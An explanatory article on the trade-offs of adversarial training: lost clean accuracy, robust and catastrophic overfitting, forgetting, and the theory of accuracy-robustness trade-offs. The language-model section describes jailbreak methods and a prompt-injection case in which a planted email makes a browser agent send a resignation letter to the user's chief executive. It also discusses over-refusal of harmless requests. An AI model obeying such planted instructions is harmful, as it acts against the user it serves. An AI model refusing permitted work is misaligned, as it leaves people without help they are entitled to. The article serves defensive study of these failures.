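# The costs of adversarial training: lost accuracy, forgetting and overfitting to the training attack

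## What adversarial training does and the costs to look for

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an attack alters inputs so that the current model gets them wrong, and the model then learns from the altered inputs. The method comes from work on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still give a confident wrong answer when someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a fast way to produce these examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave training on them the mathematical form that most later work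 uses. Developers now apply the method to large language models too. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training GPT-5.6 on attacks that a second model wrote.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images a model classifies correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 adversarially trained classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture. The adversarially trained models averaged 73.1% clean accuracy, 8.5 points lower than the ordinary ones.

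Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy. Robustness itself can also decay or collapse during training, and a language model can lose skills or start refusing harmless requests. To tell these problems apart, you need to know something about what the training does at each step.

### The objective and the attacks

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, written θ, to make the average loss small. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the model's output for input $x$ gets further from the correct label $y$. Adversarial training puts the worst loss an attacker could cause in place of the loss on the input as it stands:

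$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the data, δ is the change the attacker adds, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner step holds the weights fixed and looks for the δ that raises the loss most. The outer step holds δ fixed and moves the weights to lower the loss at $x+\delta$. The label stays the same because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. The attack starts again on each new batch, using the updated weights, so the hard examples change during training instead of being a fixed addition to the training set.

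The set $S$ is the threat model. The most common one, the ℓ∞ threat model, lets an attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most ε, the perturbation budget. With pixel values between 0 and 1, researchers usually take ε = 8/255 for the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 data set and 4/255 for ImageNet. The ℓ2 threat model instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can make large changes to a few pixels.

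The budget has to be small enough that the label stays correct. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture a uniform grey. Below that level, the choice of $S$ depends on the domain, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) note in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, where they list rotations and smooth distortions among the alternatives.

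Nobody can compute the exact worst δ for a large network in reasonable time, so an attack approximates it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does it in one step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. FGSM moves every value the full distance ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

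$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Π stands for projection, which brings the picture back inside the budget whenever a step has left it. For the ℓ∞ threat model, this means clipping each change to the range from −ε to ε. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and seven steps. With these settings, if the attack starts from the unaltered picture and a pixel's gradient keeps its sign, the pixel reaches the limit after four steps and clipping holds it there. If the sign flips after two steps, the later steps move the pixel back, whereas FGSM would have moved it the full ε in the first direction. In practice, PGD starts from a random point inside the budget, and the number in a name such as PGD-10 is the number of steps.

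The outer step is an ordinary training update with $x+\delta$ in place of $x$. This update might not lower the worst-case loss, because changing the weights also changes the worst δ. Danskin's theorem, from optimization, shows that if the loss is smooth and δ is an exact maximum, the gradient at δ gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Real networks meet neither condition. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on experimental evidence that the adversarial loss fell steadily in their training runs.

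The approximation also affects measurement, because an attack can miss a change that would have fooled the model. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs the model still gets right under a stated attack, is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy against every change in $S$. The gap can be wide when the model's gradients point the attack in useless directions, a fault called gradient masking.

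Training against an N-step attack is typically N times slower than ordinary training, according to *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020).

### A linear classifier with three weights

A linear classifier shows both steps with nothing hidden. It computes the score $w\cdot x + b$ and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. With the true label $y$ equal to +1 or −1, the margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive exactly when the answer is right. An attacker who may move each coordinate by ε does most damage by moving every one against its weight, $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. The margin then falls by

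$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

Let the weights be 3, −2 and 1, with $b = 0$, and let the input be (0.5, 0.6, 0.2) with label +1. The score is

$$3(0.5) - 2(0.6) + 1(0.2) = 0.5$$

so the classifier is right. Now set ε = 0.1. The attacker lowers the first coordinate, raises the second and lowers the third, which gives (0.4, 0.7, 0.1) and a score of

$$3(0.4) - 2(0.7) + 1(0.1) = -0.1$$

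The answer is now wrong. The margin fell by 0.6, which is 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1).

A random change of the same size would probably have done no harm. Of the eight ways to move three coordinates up or down by 0.1, only the attacker's choice flips the answer. The difference between random and chosen changes grows with the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If every weight had the same size $m$, the worst change at ε = 8/255 would shift the score by about $96m$, while random signs would typically shift it by less than $2m$, because most of the small changes cancel out. This is why training on noisy pictures is a poor substitute for training on attacked ones, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014.

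FGSM finds the exact worst case for the linear classifier because the gradient has the same sign pattern everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes from point to point within the perturbation budget, so a single step can produce a perturbation much weaker than the worst case.

The outer step then works on the reduced margin. Under the usual logistic loss, adversarial training of this classifier minimizes the average of

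$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i |w_i| - y(w\cdot x+b)\big)\Big)$$

Each weight lets an attacker shift the model's output in proportion to the weight's size, even if the weight helps little on ordinary inputs. Training can therefore lower the loss by shrinking the weights on weakly informative coordinates, but the model then loses whatever those coordinates contributed to clean accuracy.

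### Language models: a safe answer instead of a fixed label

Attacks on language models use text. In one kind, a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer the model should refuse to give, for example by appending a strange-looking suffix to a harmful request or rewriting the request as a story. Adversarial training against jailbreaks needs an attack generator, which can be a search over tokens (the word pieces a model reads) or another language model that rewrites requests. The search is slow because tokens are discrete, with no small step from one to the next, and because the number of possible suffixes grows exponentially with their length.

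In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker plants instructions in something the model will read while working for the user, such as a web page or a file. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example that the company's own automated attacker found. A user asks a browser agent, a model that can click and type on the user's behalf, to draft an out-of-office reply. The inbox contains a planted email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The agent sends the letter and never writes the out-of-office reply.

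Another form of attack is used mainly for training. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, add a small shift to each embedding and choose the shifts by gradient steps, much as PGD does with pixels. The shifted embeddings don't correspond to actual words, so no user could type them. The hope is that a model which resists them will also resist hostile prompts. Computing the shifts takes far less computation than searching over tokens.

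The objective changes along with the input. For a classifier, the attack pushes the model away from the correct label in any direction that works. For a jailbreak it pushes towards one particular harmful answer. Call the harmful request $x$, the harmful answer $h$ and a safe answer $s$, for example a short refusal. The inner step finds the alteration δ that makes $h$ most probable. The outer step then minimizes

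$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(s\mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(a\mid u)\big]$$

where $u$ is an ordinary request and $a$ a good answer to it. The first term pulls the model towards the safe answer and the second pushes it away from the harmful one. The third, the utility loss, contains no attack at all. It is there because a model could satisfy the other two by refusing every prompt it receives, and Xhonneux and colleagues report that earlier researchers had found the term necessary for exactly that reason. Training of this type needs two data sets, which Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, call the safety dataset and the utility dataset.

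Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, distinguish classifiers from language models by what has to stay constant. A classifier should keep its label when the input changes slightly, while a language model should avoid harmful output for any prompt, even one that changes the original's meaning or isn't close to any original.

Clean and robust accuracy are measured on the same test pictures with the same labels. Because the attacker may always leave a picture unchanged, a classifier's true robust accuracy can never exceed its clean accuracy. A classifier that always predicts the same class is useless, and it scores only 10% on both measures in a balanced ten-class test.

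Testing a model against jailbreaks doesn't show whether it has lost ordinary performance. The prompts under attack are harmful requests, which the model should refuse even before anyone alters them, so ordinary performance has to be measured on a separate set of prompts. A model that refuses everything is useless, even though its attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what he wants) is zero, which is a perfect score.

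For language models, several measures replace clean accuracy: scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, the share of harmless requests the model answers, and, for an agent, the share of tasks it completes when nobody has planted an attack. A model can keep its test scores and still answer far fewer harmless requests, so a claim that adversarial training left its abilities intact means little without a stated measure.

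Training against injected text can restore part of the link, because the model still has a task to finish. In the training that produced GPT-Red, OpenAI rewarded the defending models for both resisting the attack and completing their original tasks. An agent that stops work at the first suspicious sentence doesn't complete its task. OpenAI also warns that a model that refuses more or does less is naturally harder to attack, and that this is not useful robustness.

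### Six costs that get confused

| Cost | What goes wrong | How it shows in logs or tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lower clean accuracy | The model gets fewer unaltered inputs right than it would after ordinary training | A gap in clean test accuracy against an ordinarily trained model of the same architecture |
| Robust overfitting | Robustness stops carrying over from training data to new data | Robust accuracy keeps rising on training data and drifts down on test data, usually over many epochs |
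| Catastrophic overfitting | The model resists the weak attack used in training and almost nothing else | PGD accuracy collapses within an epoch or a few, on training data too, while accuracy against the training attack stays high |
| Catastrophic forgetting | A pretrained model loses skills that the new training does not exercise | Lower scores than before on tasks absent from the adversarial training data |
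| Over-refusal | A language model declines harmless requests | More refusals on harmless prompts, above all those worded like harmful ones |
| Unequal losses across groups | Some classes or groups of people lose far more than the average | Large differences in the change of clean or robust accuracy once the tester splits results by class or group |

Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting have little in common, and *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), which described robust overfitting, treats them as separate behaviours. Accuracy on the training data under a strong attack shows which one has occurred. It keeps improving in robust overfitting but falls sharply in catastrophic overfitting, which Wong and colleagues defined by that fall. The attack used in training is not enough to distinguish them, because robust overfitting also affects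 models trained with FGSM.

Someone who logs only clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy will miss catastrophic overfitting. According to *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), clean accuracy can keep rising while it happens, and *SORA* (2026) describes robustness against FGSM rising sharply at the same moment. Testing a small batch with PGD at regular intervals is enough to detect it.

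A drop in clean accuracy is easy to miss because the training log of a robust model doesn't show how accurate an ordinary model would have been. Bunzel complains that research papers rarely report that figure either.

Forgetting and over-refusal can both lower a language model's score on the same test, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to read the outputs. A wrong answer to a chemistry question the model used to get right is probably due to forgetting, but a model that refuses the question may still be able to answer it. Sorting the refusals by type of prompt also helps, as *CHASE* (2026) does with XSTest, a test set that includes safe prompts with alarming wording. A cluster of refusals around figurative language or fictional scenes suggests that the model learned to refuse them from the attacks it trained on.

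Any of the other five can include unequal losses that the table doesn't show, because every figure in it except the last is an average. A ten-class classifier that loses 5 points of clean accuracy on a balanced test may have lost 5 points in every class, or 50 points in one class and none in the others.

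## Judging whether the loss of ordinary accuracy can be avoided

Adversarially trained classifiers usually get fewer ordinary pictures right than classifiers trained the ordinary way, and researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether this loss is avoidable. If the cause lies in the pictures themselves, neither more data nor a larger network will remove the loss, and developers can only choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness. More data should help if the cause is a shortage of examples, and a larger network should help if the current one is too small.

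In an early study, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 well-known ImageNet classifiers, all of which had gone through ordinary training. The more accurate classifiers tended to be fooled by smaller changes, which seemed to show a general conflict between accuracy and robustness. Because none of the 18 had been adversarially trained, the finding has little bearing on how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training.

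### Features that predict well and break easily

The best-known argument that the loss is unavoidable comes from Tsipras and colleagues. They constructed an artificial problem in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and each input has $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

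The feature $x_1$ is the label, occasionally flipped. Each of the other features is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small. Tsipras and colleagues call $x_1$ a robust feature, because a small change can't turn +1 into −1. They call the others non-robust, because a shift of 2η can make them look as if they came from the opposite class.

With $d$ = 10,000, η = 0.03 and $p$ = 0.95, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean of 0.03 is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06 can move each weak feature 0.06 against the label, which shifts the mean to −0.03 and reduces the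 classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

A cleverer classifier that combines both kinds of feature can't escape. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if ε is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p$ = 0.95, the factor in front of δ is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

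This happens because the attack makes some inputs of one class look like clean inputs of the other. When an input has label +1 and $x_1$ = +1, the attack makes its weak features look like those of class −1. It then looks exactly like an unaltered input of class −1 whose $x_1$ happened to flip. Flipped inputs make up 5% of the clean data, so a classifier can score above 95% only if it gets some of them right by following the weak features against $x_1$. It then misclassifies the attacked inputs that look the same, which are 19 times as common.

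This argument doesn't depend on the size of the training set or the type of classifier, but it does concern an artificial problem. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, examined whether the real pictures in CIFAR-10 resemble that problem. They split the pictures into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. Removing the first 512 components left only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on the remainder still reached about 85% test accuracy. The last 1,024 components hold 0.02% of the variance, and a network trained on those alone reached 39%, compared with 10% for guessing. An attacker can easily overwrite a signal that faint. A network trained on the 16 components with the largest variance, which an attacker would find hardest to disturb, reached only about 43%.

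There is also some direct evidence that adversarial training discards fragile features. In a linear classifier for MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a certain threshold. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes a test on synthetic data whose robust and non-robust features were known beforehand. Adversarial training dropped exactly the non-robust features.

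*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that superposition is one cause of adversarial examples. Superposition occurs when a network packs more features into its internal representation than the representation has dimensions to hold cleanly. If superposition turned out to be the main cause, the loss of ordinary accuracy would be unavoidable, because a robust network would have to give up the extra features. The paper does not rule out other causes, especially in real models.

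None of this shows that pictures contain no sturdy features that could do the same job. It shows that today's networks use fragile ones.

### Too few examples to single out the right function

People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, so an accurate and robust classifier for ordinary photographs seems to exist already. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) starts from this observation and shows that adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy even when a perfect robust predictor exists. Its example is a regression problem small enough to solve by hand.

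Suppose the true function is $y = x_1 + x_3$, so the correct weights are θ* = (1, 0, 1). The training set holds one example, the input (0, 0, 1) with target 1. Infinitely many weight vectors fit it, and the fitting method picks the shortest, (0, 0, 1). We then add a second training point, (1, 1, 0), to represent an altered copy with an unchanged label. Its correct target is also 1, so the first two weights must now add up to 1, and the shortest solution becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1).

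The extra point has improved the first weight, from 0 to 0.5, and spoiled the second, which was correct at 0. How much each mistake matters depends on how much the inputs vary in that coordinate. With variances of 1 and 10, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{without the extra point:}\quad 1\,(1-0)^2 + 10\,(0-0)^2 = 1$$

$$\text{with the extra point:}\quad 1\,(1-0.5)^2 + 10\,(0-0.5)^2 = 2.75$$

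The error nearly triples, even though the true function fits the extra point perfectly. For these weights, adding the point raises the error whenever the second variance is more than three times the first. This happens because the fitting method is biased towards short weight vectors, so it spreads the correction over both coordinates regardless of their variance.

More data fixes the problem. Adding one more example, such as (1, −1, 0) with target 1, leaves (1, 0, 1) as the only solution, and the error drops to zero.

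If a similar mechanism is at work in neural networks, the accuracy gap should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and found that it did. With the full training set, the ordinary network scored 95.2% on clean pictures and the adversarially trained one 87.3%, a gap of 7.9 points. The researchers take the downward trend as a sign that the gap could disappear with infinite data, but they are extrapolating from a curve that ends well above zero. Adding unlabelled pictures, through a method called robust self-training, raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean pictures to 91.8%.

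### Classes that lie far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for firmer evidence than an appeal to human eyesight by measuring how far apart pictures of different classes lie. If two pictures with different labels are within 2ε of each other, an attacker can turn both into the same picture, and no classifier can be right about both. If they are further apart, the attacker can't do this. The distances below are ℓ∞ distances, the largest difference in any single colour value.

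| Data set | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture of another class | Smallest distance between training pictures of different classes | Twice the usual budget (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |

After Yang and colleagues removed a handful of bad examples, images from different classes were more than 2ε apart in every dataset they measured. They removed three of 73,257 images from SVHN, and a few duplicates and noisy images from Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet classes.

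They call a data distribution $r$-separated if different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and they prove that every such distribution has a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust up to a budget of $r$. The construction computes, for each class $i$,

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\ \text{class } i)$$

and answers with the class that has the smallest value. Moving $x$ by some amount changes its distance to any class by no more than that amount. Functions whose rate of change has a limit of this kind are called Lipschitz. For a picture in class $y$, $f_y$ is 0 and every other value is at least 2. An attack of size $r$ can raise $f_y$ to at most 1 and lower the others to no less than 1, so the correct class is never beaten.

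In CIFAR-10, an unaltered cat image is at distance 0 from the set of cat images and at least 0.212 from images of other classes. An attack with ε = 0.031 leaves it within 0.031 of the cat images, so it is still at least 0.181 from the other classes.

The construction needs the distance to every picture that could belong to a class, but a training set contains only a sample of them. A new cat picture isn't at distance 0 from the training cats, and it may well be nearer to a training dog. The measurements show that no test picture almost coincides with a training picture of another class, but they don't show that each test picture is closest to a training picture of its own class.

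The separation condition is also fairly easy to meet. A distance of 0.212 on CIFAR-10 means that two pictures differ by about 54 of 255 brightness levels in at least one of their 3,072 colour values. Nearly any two different photographs differ by that much, even if they show the same kind of object. Separation therefore removes an obstacle to robust classification but gives a learner little help in telling the classes apart.

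Yang and colleagues accept that existing methods fall short of the classifier they prove exists. The most robust networks in their experiments had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gaps for two of the three robust methods. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and isn't inherent.

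### Robust rules can take far more data to learn

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied how much data a learner needs when two classes are scattered around opposite centres, θ and −θ, with the same spread σ in every direction. If the spread isn't too large, one example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. For robust accuracy, they proved that a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ is enough, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and that no learning method can succeed with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$.

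An example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose $d$ = 10,000, σ = 5, and every coordinate of the centre θ is 1. A linear classifier uses a single training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. Each weight is then 1 plus noise of typical size 5, so the weights are mostly noise. But on a new clean input the noise largely cancels out, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

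An attacker can exploit every weight, including the noise. With ε = 0.5, the attack reduces accuracy to almost zero when the learner uses one example. If the learner averages four examples, robust accuracy is about 30%, and with ten it is over 99%. The classifier with the exact weights would be almost perfect under the same attack, so the low scores come entirely from the lack of data.

Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Their network fitted the training pictures even under attack, but it got about 87% of the clean test pictures right and only 47% of the attacked ones. They also found that the extra need for data disappears if every coordinate is either +1 or −1, because a classifier can undo a small attack by rounding each coordinate before using it. MNIST pictures are nearly black and white, which may explain why robustness is so much easier to achieve on them.

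Prach and Lampert prove a much harsher result, which they call "No Free Robustness". For any number of training examples, they construct a family of problems that each have a perfectly robust classifier. A simple method learns a perfectly accurate classifier for each problem, but every learning method averages below 51% robust accuracy over the family.

For a training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's, the construction uses 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, which gives 4,194,304 combinations, and a secret rule assigns a label to each combination. The last feature is a tiny number whose sign is the label. An ordinary learner reads that sign and is always right. An attacker can set the last feature to zero, so a robust learner has to know the secret rule. The training set covers at most 1.2% of the combinations, and the learner can only guess on the rest, so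 its robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

In this problem, any two inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one of the first 22 features. Because the classes are this far apart, Yang's theorem guarantees that a perfect robust classifier exists, but no learner can find it from 50,000 examples.

The secret rule is random, but pictures have a lot of structure, so the theorem shows what can go wrong, not how bad things are in practice. Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 points. This is the share of test pictures that a network provably classifies correctly under every change within the budget. They used networks with a built-in limit on how fast the output can change, not adversarial training. On a version of CIFAR-10 closer to their construction, with only the 16 strongest components and the weak ones after the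 512th, ordinary accuracy reached 86% but robust accuracy reached only 35%.

A network can also be too small to represent a robust classifier. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) summarises a line of theory known as the law of robustness. Under certain assumptions about the data, a network needs many more than $n \times d$ parameters to smoothly fit $n$ training examples of dimension $d$, but far fewer to fit them without that smoothness. For CIFAR-10, $n \times d$ is about 154 million.

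Experiments on CIFAR-10 don't suggest that network size is the present limit, though. Prach and Lampert's networks fitted the training set with certified robustness but did much worse on the test set, and the network of Schmidt and colleagues also fitted its training images under attack. A network that was too small would have failed on the training images. Prach and Lampert point out that a much larger training set might need larger networks.

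### Where the explanations conflict

The explanations lead to different expectations for a bigger training run.

| Explanation | With more data | With a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy depends on fragile features | The loss stays | The loss stays |
| Too few examples to single out the right function | The loss shrinks towards zero | No clear change, because the network can already fit the data in many ways |
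| Robust rules need more examples than accurate ones | Robust accuracy keeps rising after clean accuracy has levelled off | Little change once the network fits its training data under attack |
| The network is too small | The loss stays | The loss shrinks |

Tsipras's and Yang's theorems are both correct. They seem to contradict each other because they concern different data. In Tsipras's problem, the classes overlap, and the attack makes a typical member of one class look like a member of the other. Yang's theorem assumes a gap between the classes, which is more plausible for the four benchmarks Yang measured, at the usual budgets. But benchmark pictures are unusually clean. In a task where some inputs are ambiguous, such as faint shadows on a medical scan, the classes may overlap, and then part of the accuracy loss could be permanent.

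Tsipras and colleagues also make a weaker claim that doesn't require the classes to overlap. Even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may get their accuracy from fragile features and lose some of it when adversarial training stops them from using those features. Yang's results don't contradict this.

Recent theory makes it possible to calculate the permanent part for simple overlapping classes. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies two normally distributed classes with opposite means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes the spread in each direction. With an ℓ2 budget, the best weights are

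$$w = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ is zero if there is no attack and grows with the budget. Suppose there are two features, with means 1 and 0.2 and variances 1 and 0.01. The second feature is small but very reliable, and the most accurate classifier gives it 20 times the weight of the first. For a budget of about 0.2, τ is 0.1 and the best robust classifier gives it only twice the weight.

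| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 98.7% | 66.1% |
| Most robust | 91.5% | 82.3% |

These are the best possible classifiers for each purpose, so unlimited data would not change the figures. If the two variances were equal, adding τ would shrink both weights by the same factor, and the most accurate classifier would also be the most robust. Schmidt and colleagues studied that case, which is why robustness there requires extra data but, with enough of it, does not lower clean accuracy. Kumano also trained small transformers to distinguish pairs of image classes, and adversarial training lowered their clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% on Tiny ImageNet and from 78.0% to 74.6% on Caltech-256. Repeated runs varied by 3 to 6 points, so the second drop could be due to chance.

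*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds the distance between the most robust classifier's boundary and the most accurate one's when the classifier may take any shape. The distance is at most a constant times the attack budget ε if the boundary between the classes is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. The loss of ordinary accuracy should therefore shrink as ε does.

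The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, not only linear ones, as Morris and colleagues say when they contrast it with their own result. The two results are still compatible, because in Tsipras's problem a budget of 0.06 is large compared with the distance of most inputs from the averaging classifier's boundary, so even a small shift of the boundary can change most of the answers. The guarantee that Morris and colleagues give for finite training sets is also impractical, because the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension. At ε = 0.1 and only ten dimensions, the middle of their range is around 10²⁰ examples.

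Two other papers appear to overturn the results on sample size. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, study learning from a fixed set of candidate classifiers. They measure the set's richness by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. If some candidate is perfectly robust, a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension is enough to learn a robust classifier. Ordinary learning also needs a number proportional to the VC dimension, so Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness does not increase the number of examples needed by more than a constant factor.

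Prach and Lampert compare worst cases, so robust learning can still need far more training examples than ordinary learning on data where ordinary learning is unusually easy, such as the distribution Schmidt and colleagues chose. In the secret-rule problem, an ordinary learner needs only the few candidate rules that use the sign of the last feature, while a robust learner needs a set containing every possible rule. With 22 features, that set has a VC dimension of 4,194,304. If the robust learner needs training examples in proportion to that dimension, the result is also consistent with Prach and Lampert's theorem.

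The same two papers point to a weakness in adversarial training itself. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had already shown that picking the single candidate classifier with the lowest robust error on the training set can fail even for very simple sets of candidates, however much data there is. The new methods train many robust classifiers on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. Each classifier may be wrong somewhere within the budget around almost every input, but the errors fall in different places, so most of the classifiers are right on any given altered input. Some of the loss in ordinary accuracy may therefore come from relying on one model, but neither paper tests the idea on neural networks, and Montasser proves that the number of classifiers needed can be exponential in the VC dimension.

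The experimental results on data size conflict more directly. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap shrinks as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helps or does little harm with few examples, and that the loss appears as more are added. Both results would fit a gap that grows and then shrinks as data is added. Raghunathan and colleagues mention that Min, Chen and Karbasi derived such a curve for small perturbations in a simple model, but checked it only in simulations. The two experiments also used different perturbations and training setups, so this explanation remains a guess.

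On balance, the evidence that a shortage of data causes the loss of accuracy on benchmark pictures is stronger than the evidence that a conflict built into the pictures causes it. The methods also matter. Clean accuracy ranged from 50% to 84% among the robust ImageNet models that Bunzel compared, though some of that spread comes from differences in architecture.

A team can look for the cause of the lost accuracy by training a separate pair of models, one ordinary and one adversarial, on a quarter, half and all of its data. If the gap in ordinary accuracy between the two narrows from half the data to all of it, more data is worth collecting. If it doesn't, and the adversarial model does poorly under attack even on its training set, a larger network is worth trying.

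### When clean accuracy goes up

Adversarial training sometimes improves clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues saw this when they trained on small subsets of MNIST and, less clearly, of CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. With so few examples, the altered copies act as extra training data and keep the model from relying on chance patterns in the sample. This helps only if a good ordinary classifier should ignore the alterations anyway. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank and then became a loss.

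Adversarial training on the full MNIST training set barely changes ordinary accuracy. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports 99.48% for ordinary training and 99.46% for adversarial training with 40 attack steps, a difference of two images in a test set of 10,000. Ordinary accuracy on MNIST is so close to 100% that the dataset is a poor test of how much accuracy adversarial training loses.

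Whether ordinary accuracy falls also depends on the type of change made to the pictures. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on rotated and shifted pictures, each time using whichever of ten random versions the network handled worst. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under the worst rotations and shifts rose from 0.2% to 73.9%.

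## Setting the loss function, the data and the strength of the attack

Developers can influence how much clean accuracy a model loses in adversarial training and how much robustness it gains, mainly through their choice of loss function, training data and perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, adjusting the loss function mostly raises either clean or robust accuracy at the expense of the other, while adding training data has raised both.

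### The TRADES loss

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduces TRADES, a loss function with an adjustable balance between accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under attack. The loss is based on splitting the errors a model makes under attack into separate types.

An input counts as a robust error if at least one change within the budget leads to a wrong answer. The attacker may leave the input alone, so every input the model already gets wrong is a robust error. Each remaining robust error is an input that the model gets right but that lies within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. No input belongs to both groups, so the two error rates add up:

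$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

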